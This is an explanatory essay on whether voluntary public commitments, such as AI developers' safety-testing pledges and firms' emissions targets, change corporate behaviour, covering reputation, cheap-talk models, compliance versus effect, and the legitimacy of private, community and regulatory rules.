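# Do voluntary public commitments change how technology firms behave?

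## What is a voluntary public commitment, and how could it change what a firm does?

A voluntary public commitment is a firm's published promise to act in a way that no law required when it made the promise. Technology companies have promised to test AI models before release, remove hate speech, cut their carbon emissions and keep their software out of parts of websites that owners have closed to automated visitors. The practice is older than the AI industry, and much of the research on it comes from environmental policy. Prakash's survey from the early 2000s, *Factors in Firms and Industries Affecting the Outcomes of Voluntary Measures*, reported more than 300 environmental agreements of this sort in the European Union and 30,000 local ones in Japan, many of them between a single firm and a municipality.

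Regulators with shrinking budgets saw these promises as a cheaper way to meet their goals, and firms liked choosing their own methods. Many environmental groups distrusted the promises because firms and officials could settle the terms privately and firms often checked their own performance. Supporters and opponents sometimes drew opposite conclusions about the same programme, according to Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future.

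A statement of values, such as "we take safety seriously", is not a commitment because it specifies no action that a firm could fail to take. The term "voluntary" can also cover commitments that are expensive to refuse. Some governments, for example, have offered firms relief from a heavy tax in exchange for a promise that no law obliged the firms to make.

### Four kinds of promise

The simplest kind of voluntary public commitment is a promise by a single firm. Microsoft, for example, has said it will be carbon negative by 2030, meaning it will remove more carbon dioxide from the air than it emits. A firm that promises alone chooses the target, the wording and the date, and can later change all three.

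In a joint industry pledge, competing firms (the signatories) sign the same text, usually through a trade association. A much-studied example is the American Chemistry Council's Responsible Care programme, which aims to reduce chemical hazards. According to Prakash, large chemical firms designed and promoted it because they expected to receive most of the goodwill it would bring to the industry.

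Governments broker a third kind of commitment, in which officials draft or negotiate the terms and firms decide whether to join. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched the 33/50 program, which invited companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by 33% by 1992 and by 50% by 1995. The AI commitments that the White House obtained in 2023 are also of this kind, as is the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities of September 2026. Duball listed its six company signatories in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

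The last kind of commitment is a company's public statement that it follows an existing community norm, one that began outside the firms. Since 1994, website owners have used a file named robots.txt to list the pages that automated crawlers should leave alone. Web developers devised that convention, and several AI companies now say publicly that their crawlers respect it. The norm would remain even if a company withdrew its statement.

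Real commitments don't always fit just one of these types. In 1995 the Federation of German Industries issued a declaration on global warming without any government incentive or threat of regulation. The government later pressed for more, and the industries tightened their goals to avoid mandatory rules, which turned their joint pledge into something close to a negotiated one.

### Reading the text of a promise

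A reader can learn a lot from the wording of a commitment before looking for evidence about the firm's conduct. The important details are whom it binds, what it requires and by what date, who can check compliance, what happens after a breach, and who can change the text.

A scheme that the Danish Energy Agency began in 1996 addressed nearly all of them. The agency offered energy-intensive firms an almost complete rebate on Denmark's green taxes if they signed an agreement on energy efficiency. At first, each firm had to complete a verified energy audit and then carry out, within three years, every measure that met a set payback test. A firm that did not follow through had to repay the whole rebate. The agreement had two parties, so the firm could not revise it alone.

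Most promises are less specific. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, pointed to wording such as "empowering trust and safety teams", which leaves open how much power would be enough. They recommended that a commitment specify its goal and the evidence that would show completion, let the public verify the result, and apply to companies that are in a position to fulfil it. For example, a promise to guard model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, requires little of a company that trains no models of its own.

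Prakash describes four grades of audit, from least to most credible with outsiders: audits by the firm itself, by managers from its industry association, by outside auditors paid by the firm, and by outside auditors paid by someone else.

A firm's power to rewrite its own commitment gets the least attention and may matter most. In 2017 Finnair announced that it would cut the intensity of its carbon emissions to about 17% below the 2013 level by 2020. Nothing in that promise prevented the airline from replacing it. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) reports that in 2020 Finnair's financial statements did not mention the target and contained two new ones, for 2025 and 2045.

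### How a promise could alter conduct

The most familiar way a public commitment could change what a firm does is through the firm's reputation. When a firm publishes a promise, customers, employees, investors and journalists come to expect the promised conduct. If they find out that the firm has broken the promise, some customers buy less, some employees leave, some investors sell their shares and some journalists write hostile articles. Managers foresee this and keep the promise. This works only if every step happens, and the step most likely to fail is people finding out about a broken promise.

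Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, examined 1,041 firms whose emissions targets ended in 2020. Of these, 633 met the target, 88 missed it, and 320 stopped reporting on it without disclosing an outcome. The press covered three of the 88 failures. The researchers found that the failed firms, as a group, faced no significant penalty in share prices, the tone of media coverage, environmental ratings or shareholder proposals. Yet announcing these targets had brought firms better media coverage and environmental ratings.

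The three exceptions, FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear, had all admitted the failure in their own sustainability reports. Kraft Heinz's shares did about 5.8% worse than expected around the time of the articles about it, and FedEx's did about 4.2% worse. Two cases prove little, but they suggest that a penalty can follow when the news spreads, and that it then falls on the firms that were honest enough to report their own failure.

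Joint promises complicate reputation further, because outsiders often judge an industry as a whole. A chemical company that spends nothing on safety still enjoys some of the goodwill its competitors paid for. Prakash's remedy is a logo or certificate that shows the public which firms take part, so that the benefit goes to those that bear the cost.

A commitment can also change how a firm works internally. To honour a promise, managers set aside a budget, hire staff and write procedures. Once these exist, the promised act is easier to perform, some employees' careers depend on it, and stopping it requires someone to make and defend a decision. The best evidence for this concerns executive pay. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Corporate Emissions Target Announcements*, studied 2,417 announcements made between 2006 and 2023. Firms that tied executives' pay to environmental and social measures were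 more likely to announce a target, and more likely to cut emissions afterwards. Among firms whose share price fell on the announcement, only those with such pay schemes went on to reduce their emissions intensity significantly. This fits the idea that internal arrangements help a firm keep its promise. It could also be that boards that had already decided to cut emissions adopted the target and the pay scheme together, and the public promise added little.

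Public promises can also change what firms do by changing what they expect from competitors. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) describes AI development as a possible collective action problem, in which competition keeps even well-meaning companies from adopting better practices. Suppose two AI companies would each gladly spend three months testing a model if the other did too. Each fears that the other will release early and take its customers, so neither tests. If both publicly promise to test and each believes the other, they no longer have that fear, and both test.

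The effect of a commitment depends on what the companies want. If each would prefer to skip testing while its rival tests, a company that believes its rival's promise to test has a reason to skip testing itself. *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry* (Farrell, 1987) models firms deciding whether to enter a market with room for only one. It shows that costless talk helps them coordinate partly, but never completely if their interests conflict even slightly.

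More demanding promises are harder to sustain. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, modelled two states that start with tariffs of 100% and agree to lower them. As the agreed cut grows, the gain from cheating rises faster than the gain from cooperating. A 5% cut holds if a state that cheats loses cooperation for two periods, but even permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%. The model concerns governments, but the logic carries over to firms. The more a shared promise requires of each firm, the more a firm gains by breaking it, and the more severely the others must be able to retaliate.

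The last route is regulatory threat, the prospect that a government will legislate if firms do not act themselves. Firms may promise to act to show that a law is unnecessary, and must then keep enough of the promise for legislators to stay persuaded. Japan's business federation, the Keidanren, adopted its environmental action plan in 1997 partly to avoid mandatory rules on greenhouse gases, and the possibility of a tax or a trading scheme has helped hold companies to it. A firm may also expect a law to come anyway and want a head start. In their study of announcements, Jiang and colleagues looked at the main events around a US proposal to make climate disclosure compulsory. Share prices fell overall, but they fell less for firms that already had emissions targets, perhaps because investors saw the targets as insurance.

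The threat of a law changes what firms do only if they believe it. The 2026 White House accord says its steps might one day become law, but President Trump promised on the day of signing not to limit AI development (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

### When talk is cheap

Economists call communication cheap talk when it is costless, non-binding and unverifiable. Such talk can still have value, and Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, explain why with the example of a job applicant named Sally and an employer named Rayco.

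Rayco wants an able worker in its demanding job and a less able worker in its undemanding one, and it thinks Sally is equally likely to be either. In the first version of the story, an able Sally gets a payoff of 2 from the demanding job and 0 from the undemanding one, while a less able Sally gets 0 from the demanding job and 1 from the undemanding one. Sally therefore has no reason to lie. She tells Rayco her ability, Rayco believes her, and both do well, even though what she says doesn't itself affect her payoff.

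If the demanding job instead pays better and Rayco cannot easily monitor performance, a less able Sally gets 2 from that job and still only 1 from the undemanding one. Sally will then call herself able whatever her ability, so Rayco learns nothing from the claim and goes back to its original guess. With the payoffs in this example, Rayco does best to offer everyone the undemanding job, so the able Sally, who told the truth, loses as well.

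When a company announces "we will test our models thoroughly", the promise usually doesn't help outsiders tell whether the company is careful. Careful and careless companies both want customers and legislators to think they are careful, so if neither loses anything by making the promise or breaking it, both will make it. This also hurts the careful company, because it can't set itself apart by anything it says.

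Between these extremes, when the speaker is tempted to exaggerate only a little, Farrell and Rabin report that vague statements can convey some information where precise ones would not be believable. So a vague pledge is not proof of bad faith. But as the interests of speaker and listener diverge, statements convey less information.

Attaching a cost to a promise can make it more credible. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), which is about rival states, defines a credible commitment as one that adversaries believe the promiser will uphold. The *Summary of Decoding Intentions*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), adds that they may believe it because the promiser would suffer politically, financially or in reputation if it backed down. CSET applies four kinds of cost to AI. A public promise can tie the promiser's hands, because breaking it would be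 damaging. Investment in testing facilities is a sunk cost, incurred at the outset. Continuing verification imposes instalment costs, which recur over time. Reducible costs are incurred up front, but the promiser can offset them later. The experiments in Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) found that all four can raise credibility when the cost is high, but only reducible costs can do so when it is low.

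Investors seem able to identify some of the promises that will cost a firm money, and to mark down its shares when they expect it to spend that money. In the 2,417 emissions announcements, share prices fell by an average of about 0.24% over five days, relative to the change predicted from the overall market. The fall was larger for firms that had outside assurance of their emissions data or a long record of publishing them. Firms whose shares fell further also cut their emissions intensity by more afterwards.

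### Keep, break or rewrite

A simple model illustrates how these factors combine when a firm decides whether to keep a promise. Keeping it costs C and brings a benefit B, for a net cost of C − B. If the firm secretly breaks the promise, outsiders detect the breach with probability d and the firm then loses L, so its expected loss is dL. The firm can also openly rewrite the promise and lose R through embarrassment and criticism. It chooses the option with the smallest expected loss, so it keeps the promise only if C − B is less than both dL and R.

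Let C = 50, B = 10 and L = 200. Keeping the promise then always costs 40, and the outcome depends on d and R.

| Chance of detection and cost of rewriting | Keep (C − B) | Break (dL) | Rewrite (R) | What the firm does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = 0.1, R = 25 | 40 | 20 | 25 | breaks it |
| d = 0.4, R = 25 | 40 | 80 | 25 | rewrites it |
| d = 0.4, R = 60 | 40 | 80 | 60 | keeps it |
| d = 0.1, R = 60 | 40 | 20 | 60 | breaks it |

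In this example, the firm keeps its promise only when the chance of detecting a breach is above 20% and rewriting the promise costs more than 40. While rewriting costs 25, any chance of detection above 12.5% leads the firm to revise the promise openly instead of breaching it secretly, but even certain detection does not make the firm keep it. Raising only the cost of rewriting has no effect, as the bottom row shows.

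Each way a commitment can change conduct works by changing one or more of these variables. Staff and procedures already in place lower C. C also falls when the firm is confident that rivals will take the same care, because it no longer expects to lose customers by being careful. The threat of regulation raises L, and it also raises R if legislators treat a weakened promise as a reason to act.

Emissions data suggest that firms may similarly drop a commitment rather than break it. Jiang and colleagues found that targets disappeared more often in countries with mandatory environmental disclosure or a price on carbon. One explanation they offer is that visibly missing a target hurts a firm more in those countries, which gives it more reason to drop the target. Of the disappeared targets set in absolute terms, 63% would have been missed, based on disclosed emissions. The researchers also acknowledge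 that firms in countries without these policies may report their successes less reliably.

The model leaves out a lot, since it assumes that the firm knows all five numbers, decides once, and cannot influence d. Real firms can influence d by staying quiet about their failures, and of the 88 that missed their 2020 targets, only 26 acknowledged it in a sustainability report. A firm that quietly drops a target is rewriting its commitment, but it incurs much less than the full R.

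### Signing, compliance and effect

Signing a promise, complying with it and being affected by it are easy to confuse. A firm complies if it does what the promise says, whatever its reason. The promise's effect is the difference between how the firm acts and how it would have acted without the promise.

Suppose that 100 firms sign a promise to have outsiders test every product before release, and a year later 80 of them do. The compliance rate is 80%. But if 70 of those 80 would have hired testers anyway because their customers insisted on it, the promise raised the share of firms using outside testers by only ten percentage points. In the model, B exceeded C for those 70 firms, so they had nothing to gain by breaking or rewriting the promise.

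For most of their history, the international whaling agreements set total catch quotas at roughly what the whaling industry wanted to catch, so compliance was almost perfect but the quotas had little effect on whaling (Raustiala, 2000, *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation*). Even the compliance was partly fictional, since evidence later emerged that the Soviet Union had falsified its figures. Similarly, German industries had met most of the goals in their 1995 declaration on global warming by 2000, five years early. But in cement, the one sector with long enough records for a comparison, fuel efficiency improved at about the same yearly rate under the declaration as over the two decades before it.

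High compliance can even be a warning sign that a commitment requires little. Downs and colleagues imagine a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts, finds no more of them in a district that has cut its rehearsals by 75%, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. She overlooks that the under-rehearsed orchestra chose easier music. Firms that write their own promises can likewise choose ones that are easy to keep. Downs and colleagues propose asking how deep an agreement is, meaning how far it requires the parties to depart from what they would have done without it.

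Comparing signatories with other firms is not enough to measure the effect of signing, because some kinds of firm are more likely to sign than others. This problem is called selection. Suppose the example also includes 100 firms that did not sign, 40 of which test their products. Signatories now appear to be ahead by 40 percentage points, four times the true effect. The other 30 points arise because firms already inclined to test were more likely to sign. Researchers cannot directly observe how many signatories would have tested without signing, which is 70 in the example, so they need statistical methods to estimate it.

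Judging a promise by whether the firm kept it can also understate its effect. If a firm promises to halve its emissions and cuts them by 30%, but would have cut them by only 10% without the promise, then the promise increased the cut by 20 percentage points even though the firm broke it. If a rival promises a 10% cut and delivers it, but would have made the same cut anyway, its promise had no effect even though the rival kept it.

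## What makes a voluntary commitment legitimate?

A rule is legitimate if the people concerned accept it, or if they have good reason to accept it. *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) calls these sociological and normative legitimacy. An institution has sociological legitimacy when people widely believe that it has the right to rule, and normative legitimacy when it does have that right. A survey could establish the first, but the second is a matter of judgement. An institution can have either kind without the other. For example, shoppers may trust a seal that an industry awards to itself, or ignore a demanding standard because they have never heard of it.

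The more a voluntary commitment takes the place of public rules, the more legitimacy, or "right to rule", it needs. A bakery that promises to use free-range eggs governs nobody, so the phrase may sound too grand for its promise. But when an AI company decides how much testing a potentially dangerous model needs, it decides for people who will bear the risk and had no say. If the company adds that its promise makes a law unnecessary, it is asking the public to leave the rule-making to it.

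Accepting a rule as legitimate differs from finding it useful. Buchanan and Keohane say that legitimacy gives people a "content-independent" reason to comply, meaning one that holds whatever they think of the particular rule. A club member who agreed to follow the club's rules has such a reason to follow even a rule she finds silly. Legitimacy also requires less than justice does. People disagree about what is just, and if each supported only the institution she thought best, no institution would get enough support to function.

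### Why people accept a rule

In *Managing Legitimacy*, Suchman (1995) distinguished three kinds of legitimacy by why people accept an organisation. Pragmatic legitimacy rests on their self-interest, moral legitimacy on their approval, and cognitive legitimacy on their finding the organisation understandable and taking it for granted. Suppose an AI company promises to publish its safety test results before releasing a model. A bank choosing between models may welcome the promise because it needs the results. A consumer group may welcome it because its members think people exposed to a risk should know about it. If every developer published such results for twenty years, engineers might find it unthinkable to release a model without them.

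Black's *Constructing and contesting legitimacy and accountability in polycentric regulatory regimes* (2008) describes pragmatic legitimacy as the least resilient kind and cognitive legitimacy as the most resilient. A bank that supports a commitment because the published tests help it choose a supplier may lose interest once it has chosen one. Few people campaign against a practice they take for granted, but for the same reason few check whether it still works.

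People can support the same scheme for different reasons. The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) certifies wood from forests that meet its environmental and social standards. Black describes consumers who accept the FSC on moral grounds and suppliers who accept it because those consumers prefer certified wood. *Legitimacy and the Privatization of Environmental Governance* (Cashore, 2002) uses forest certification to explain how private schemes gain the authority to make rules. Their founders bypass the state and work through the supply chain, where buyers can reward companies that comply and put pressure on the rest.

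The Forest Stewardship Council (FSC) has tried to damage the brands of companies that do not conform, so refusing to sign can be expensive. Market-driven schemes also differ from ordinary industry pledges in how they are run. Their defining features include procedures for involving a wide range of stakeholders and a requirement that someone verify compliance, according to *Can Non-State Certification Systems Bolster State-Centered Efforts to Promote Sustainable Development* (Levin, Cashore and Koppell, 2009).

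A private rule-maker needs acceptance more than a government agency does, because it has no law to fall back on. It also needs people to change their behaviour, not merely tolerate its rules. Black uses the term "legitimacy communities" for the groups whose acceptance a rule-maker seeks, and she identifies four kinds of demand they make. Constitutional demands concern written rules and fair procedure, justice demands concern the organisation's goals, functional demands concern its expertise and results, and democratic demands concern whom it represents.

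A rule-maker often cannot meet all these demands. Firms tend to want a governing board of technical experts or their own representatives, while campaigners and governments want a broader one. ICANN, the body that coordinates internet domain names, tried to win acceptance by imitating the procedures of the Internet Engineering Task Force, whose authority the internet community widely recognises. Black cites one scholar who concluded that the imitation largely failed, and another who concluded that ICANN changed its membership and structure so often to satisfy different critics that it had little legitimacy with any of them.

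Some organisations ignore groups whose support they do not need. An AI developer that depends on investors and business customers may work hard to satisfy them while paying little attention to people who never buy its products but could be harmed by an accident.

### Good reasons to accept a rule

The usual terms for judging whether a rule deserves acceptance come from the political scientist Fritz Scharpf. A rule has input legitimacy when the people it governs participate in making it, and output legitimacy when it solves their problems effectively. According to Scharpf (1998), in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, participants who disagree can seek the widest possible agreement or let the majority decide. Firms drafting a joint pledge have to rely on agreement because any of them can walk away, which gives the least willing firm considerable influence over the text.

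Schmidt's *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* (2013) added throughput legitimacy, which concerns what happens between participation and results. It depends on whether the process works efficiently, whether the people running it answer for their decisions, and how open it is to scrutiny and consultation. Good results can partly make up for weak participation, and strong participation can partly make up for poor results. A good process is unlikely to persuade the public to overlook bad results or its own exclusion, but a corrupt, biased or incompetent process discredits even a rule that works well and that many people helped to write.

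The company that promised to publish its tests will earn little credit from an elaborate procedure for approving reports if the tests are weak. If employees reveal that managers altered the results, the company will lose credit even if the model was safe.

Scharpf and Schmidt wrote about the European Union, whose member states hold elections. Buchanan and Keohane sought standards for bodies such as the World Trade Organization, which has no electorate of its own. They argue that the consent of states is not enough to make such a body legitimate. Many governments do not represent their people, and a weak state can hardly stay out of the world trading system, so its consent is barely voluntary. The same doubt applies when a small supplier agrees to a dominant customer's code of conduct.

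They propose three substantive tests instead. An institution must not persist in serious injustice, which they understand mainly as violating human rights. It must provide benefits that people could not otherwise obtain, and its claim to legitimacy weakens if a feasible alternative would provide significantly more. Its conduct must also match its own procedures and goals, which they call institutional integrity. An institution does not have to pass every test perfectly, but its claim is stronger the more tests it satisfies and the more fully it satisfies them.

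Buchanan and Keohane's example of failed integrity is the United Nations Oil-for-Food Programme, which let Iraq sell oil under sanctions to pay for food. More than half of the companies involved paid illegal surcharges or kickbacks to Saddam Hussein and his associates. Buchanan and Keohane find it even more damning that UN bodies allegedly failed to follow the organisation's accountability procedures.

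Keohane later adapted these standards to territories without strong governments. Applying them to companies stretches them further, because a company's managers answer to owners whose interests may conflict with the public's. The comparison with alternatives then becomes the hardest test for a company to pass. If a promise to publish test results helps block a feasible law that would have protected people significantly better, the promise has a poor claim to legitimacy even if the company keeps it fully.

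Outsiders often cannot tell whether an institution passes these tests, but they can more easily tell whether it gives them the information to judge. Buchanan and Keohane compare this to buying a used car. If the seller will not let an independent mechanic examine the car, the buyer may reasonably infer that something is wrong with it. Likewise, if an institution persistently withholds the information outsiders need to judge it, they have reason to presume that it is illegitimate.

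They also distinguish being accountable from being accountable to the right people. The World Bank has long been closely accountable to its biggest donors, but this has done little for the people its rules affect. Information should therefore reach both an institution's official overseers and critics who want to change the terms of its accountability.

### Rules that a community makes for itself

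In 1517 the Swiss village of Törbel adopted a rule that no citizen could send more cows to the shared alpine pasture than he could feed through the winter. The villagers wrote the rule, lived under it and could see how much hay their neighbours had stored. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom used Törbel as a case in *Governing the Commons* (1990), a study of how people manage shared pastures, water and fisheries without privatising them or handing them to the state.

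Ostrom found eight design principles in the arrangements that lasted. The community knows who may use the resource and where its boundaries are. The rules suit local conditions, and most of the people they affect can help change them. Monitors are members of the community or answer to it. Penalties start small and increase with the seriousness and frequency of breaches. Members can settle disputes quickly and cheaply, and outside governments respect their right to organise. Where the resource is large, small groups operate within larger ones.

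She offered these principles to explain why such institutions endure and why members keep complying. Several of the principles also give members good reason to accept the rules, because the people who write the rules know the work, suffer the consequences of a mistake and can correct it.

A community could also write the rule about publishing safety tests. Suppose people who test AI models at companies, universities and charities form an open working group and agree on what a test report should contain. They know, for instance, that a model may fail a task under one set of instructions and complete it under another, so they require each report to describe the instructions used. Several companies then announce that they follow the group's format.

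The arrangement does well by Ostrom's standards on local knowledge and on participation by those who do the work. It does badly on boundaries, because a company can release a model without joining the group. The robots.txt convention has the same weakness, since anyone can run a crawler. Monitoring is also weak. Törbel's villagers could look into a neighbour's barn, but the working group cannot see a test that a company keeps to itself.

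A more serious objection is that communities may leave out the people their rules affect. In Törbel, the villagers who set the limit also bore much of the harm from overgrazing, whereas the AI testers would bear only a small part of the harm from a dangerous model. If none of them works on how chatbots affect children, the report format may omit the subject without anyone intending it.

Defenders of community rules can reply that the group can widen its membership. The FSC, for example, divides its members into social, environmental and economic chambers to balance their voting power. But the conflicts over expertise and representation suggest that each added constituency makes agreement harder. Buchanan and Keohane's less demanding standard does not require everyone affected to take part, provided that the institution publishes its reasons and outsiders can contest them. This helps the working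 group only if its members respond to criticism. A parents' organisation whose comments change nothing has been heard, but it has less say in the rules than a villager in Törbel had.

### Promises that outsiders can test

A firm that lets outsiders verify its conduct can ask for acceptance without representing anyone or relying on trust in its managers. Outsiders can look at the evidence and decide whether the firm did what it promised. Verification also helps with the problem of empty promises, since a careless company has more to lose than a careful one by letting an inspector in.

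The evidence has to be usable. Buchanan and Keohane require that people can obtain it without undue effort or expense, that someone has assembled and explained it, that it reaches the people who are supposed to judge, and that those people have a motive to use it. A company could publish 4,000 pages of raw test output before a release and meet at most the first of these conditions.

In addition to what formal inspectors find, journalists, researchers and campaign groups may each hold a piece of information about an institution. Its managers do not know who holds which piece, or when someone will put the pieces together. Buchanan and Keohane call this "productive uncertainty" and argue that it gives insiders a reason to avoid conduct that would look bad if it became public.

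Suppose an AI company runs 40 safety tests and publishes only the 30 with reassuring results. It hires an auditor to check that the published figures match its records, and the auditor truthfully reports that they do. Customers see a verified promise but not the ten results they most need. A broader assignment would include comparing the number of tests published with the number run. Only a much broader assignment would include judging whether the company ran the right tests.

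The example illustrates the main objection to treating verification as a basis for legitimacy. The firm may have chosen both an easy standard and its own auditor. An audit can show that the firm did what it promised, but this gives the public no reason to think that the promise requires enough.

Part of the remedy is to have an outside body write the standard and someone other than the firm choose and pay the auditor, as in the most credible of the four kinds of audit that Prakash describes. Publishing the standard also helps, because critics can attack a precise but lenient standard more effectively than a vague one.

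Firms can still choose among standards. Levin and colleagues observe that in forestry, companies and trade associations may set up competing standards when the founders of a certification scheme refuse to relax theirs. Public attention and competition may later bring the standards closer together. Until then, a buyer faces two labels, both honestly audited, and needs some other reason to prefer one standard. Verification therefore works best when the standard already has a respected source, such as a professional community or a legislature.

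Being examined can also change the organisation. Black cites accounting research which found that an organisation's members can come to plan and judge their work using the auditors' categories. This could be good for the AI company if its engineers start to take missing results seriously. But doctors and teachers in several European countries have complained that audits and performance targets pull their institutions away from their central purpose. Engineers who know that an auditor will look at 40 particular tests may likewise come to think that passing those tests is all that safety requires.

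### Rules backed by a regulator

An elected legislature gives a regulator legal authority to make rules, within limits, on a particular problem. The regulator typically publishes a draft, invites comments and explains its decision. A firm that thinks the regulator has exceeded its powers can go to court, and legislators can question officials, cut the regulator's budget or change the law. These procedures give even people who dislike a rule a reason to accept it.

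Under such a system, the promise to publish safety tests would become a duty. Suppose the agency proposes a list of tests, and developers object that publishing full results on biological weapons would help people who want to build them. The agency lets developers withhold those details from the public but requires them to submit the full results to its staff. One company asks for a wider exemption, is refused, and goes to court. Whatever the court decides, the company cannot rewrite the rule on its own, and a competitor that never wanted to publish anything has to comply too.

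The public has only indirect control over much of what government does. Buchanan and Keohane point out that officials in any modern state make many decisions that voters never consider, so popular influence on some of these decisions is nominal. Closer political supervision could strengthen the public's control, but governments often make agencies independent precisely to keep politicians from interfering. Black's *Calling Regulators to Account* describes a tension between independence, political control and political accountability that leaves regulators' responsibilities ambiguous.

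Critics of regulation have a stronger complaint about how agencies perform. An agency may lack people who understand the technology. It may fall under the influence of the industry it oversees, which economists call capture, for example because its staff rely on companies for information or hope to work for them later. It may also be very slow. Coglianese and Nash report in *Promoting Self-Governance via Public Recognition* that new environmental legislation in the United States has been at a virtual standstill since the early 1990s. The country's workplace safety regulator has struggled for decades to adopt new rules in the face of scientific uncertainty, conflict between interest groups and possible court review. Many hazardous or potentially hazardous chemicals that workers encounter daily remain unregulated.

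Some of that slowness comes from the procedures that make the rules legitimate. Consultation takes time, and officials write their reasoning more carefully when they expect a judge to read it. A regulator that skipped consultation and careful written reasoning would act faster but have a weaker claim to obedience.

The best reply to the complaint about capture is that a firm that writes its own rule already has the conflict of interest that people fear a regulator might develop, and it has no independent court or legislature above it to correct the result. The complaints about slowness and lack of expertise are harder to answer, but a legislature can reduce both problems by setting the duty in law and leaving the technical details to people who can revise them quickly. For instance, the law might require developers to publish safety test results, while the working group of testers maintains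 the list of tests and outside auditors check that no results are missing.

Private and public rules have combined in a similar way before. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, let rich countries meet part of their targets by paying for emissions cuts in developing countries. The projects were also supposed to promote sustainable development, but critics said few did. Reopening the treaty would have been slow and might have led governments to retreat from their existing commitments. Private organisations instead created the Gold Standard, a certificate for projects that qualified under the treaty and passed additional environmental and social tests. Levin and colleagues call this relationship symbiotic, because the private scheme repaired a weakness in the public one and could benefit from some of its authority.

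### Do legitimacy and effect go together?

There is good reason to expect legitimate rules to change behaviour more than other rules do. Research on government regulation suggests that whether people comply can depend significantly on whether they see the rules and the regulator as legitimate, and Black argues that acceptance matters even more for rule-makers who cannot punish anyone. But a rule may also win acceptance because it requires little of firms beyond what they already do.

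According to Levin and colleagues' summary, *Can non-state global governance be legitimate?* (Bernstein and Cashore, 2007) describes three phases through which certification schemes can become legitimate. The first firms to join include those that already meet much of the standard and those that campaigners have shamed or boycotted. Other firms, which would have to spend more to comply, stay out until the scheme relaxes its requirements. If the scheme then wins broad support from business, social and environmental groups, it reaches the last phase, political legitimacy, in which a community accepts shared rule as appropriate and justified.

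Suppose a strict standard requires 40 safety tests, and five of an industry's 50 AI developers sign. Four of them already run 40 tests, and the fifth goes from 20 to 40. Now suppose the standard instead requires ten tests, and all 50 developers sign. Of these, 45 already run at least ten, and the other five each go from five to ten. The easier standard attracts ten times as many signatories but adds only 25 tests, compared with 20 under the strict one, so counting signatures would exaggerate its advantage.

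Official approval can be just as poor a guide. In 2000 the EPA started the National Environmental Performance Track, which recognised industrial facilities as environmental leaders. Members had to comply with the law and make progress towards their own goals, which went beyond it. In return they received public praise, fewer routine inspections and less paperwork. Successive EPA leaders praised the programme, which attracted 783 facilities before the agency closed it in 2009. Coglianese and Nash studied five matched sets of member and non-member facilities and surveyed many more. They found no evidence that members systematically outperformed similar facilities. Members stood out mainly for valuing and seeking government recognition. Some might have done worse without the programme, but the findings do not support the idea that public esteem had identified or created leaders.

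Researchers have sometimes been too generous to private schemes as well. *The hidden costs of global supply chain solutions* (2021) criticises a widespread assumption that private schemes for improving labour and environmental conditions are imperfect but will get better with adjustment. According to the paper, the evidence that these schemes work is sparse and highly uneven.

A voluntary commitment can stay widely accepted for a long time without having much effect, because outsiders can see membership, logos and consultation meetings but not what firms would have done otherwise. Its normative legitimacy depends more on its effect. If a promise is meant to make AI models safer but makes no difference to how developers test or release them, it provides none of the benefit that was supposed to justify accepting it. Buchanan and Keohane's comparison with alternatives would also count against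 it, however popular it was.

A rule-maker may also have to give up some of its power to win acceptance. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, wanted the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund to help enforce them. Both objected to its blacklists of non-compliant countries, and according to Black it had to drop the lists in return for their help. Because it gained powerful partners but lost a sanction, we cannot tell from the change in its legitimacy alone whether its standards became more or less effective.

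Rules can also change behaviour without being legitimate. A large customer can make a supplier publish its safety tests by threatening to buy elsewhere, even if the supplier thinks the customer has no right to make such rules. Sometimes legitimacy hardly matters. Buchanan and Keohane give the example of driving on the agreed side of the road, which most people do out of self-interest once everyone knows which side it is. Developers might similarly adopt a common format for test reports because it saves them work.

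Few safety promises are convenient to keep, and self-interest and fear are unreliable reasons for keeping the others. A supplier that publishes its tests only to please one customer, for example, can stop when the contract ends. Buchanan and Keohane argue that moral commitments can sustain an institution when interests change or threats weaken.

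## What do decades of environmental programmes show?

Environmental programmes offer the longest and best-measured record of what firms do after they make voluntary commitments. American state and federal governments alone run perhaps 200 of them (Coglianese and Nash, 2016, *Motivating Without Mandates*). Many firms joined these programmes and many similar firms did not, but US law required both groups to report their pollution. Since 1987 the EPA has collected yearly figures for its Toxics Release Inventory from individual factories on their releases of more than 200 toxic chemicals. Researchers can therefore check what members did without relying on the organisers' accounts.

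Factories report these figures themselves, with little oversight, and they may estimate their releases instead of measuring them, so a change in method can look like a fall in releases. The weight of the chemicals can also be a poor guide to the harm they do. Harrison's *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs* shows this with Canada's equivalent inventory, in which the total weight of on-site releases fell by 30% between 1993 and 1998. When Harrison and a colleague, Antweiler, adjusted the figures for toxicity, they found that the total had risen by 9%.

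### How researchers look for an effect

The easiest way to judge a programme, comparing pollution at the end with pollution in an earlier year, can be very misleading. Canada's ARET programme, which began in 1994, asked firms to cut their releases of toxic chemicals. Each facility could choose any starting year after 1987, including one in which it had polluted unusually heavily. Participants reported a 67% fall in releases by the end of 1998, but roughly half of that reduction came before the programme began.

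Researchers estimate a programme's effect by comparing members with firms that did not join, but this can overstate or understate the effect because firms choose whether to join. Some analysts who evaluated the energy conservation schemes of the 1970s warned that many volunteers would have saved energy anyway, which would make a scheme look more effective than it was. Another analyst, Keating, argued that the volunteers might be those with the most to gain from taking part, who would have saved less than everyone else without the scheme. Comparing them with non-participants would then understate the scheme's effect.

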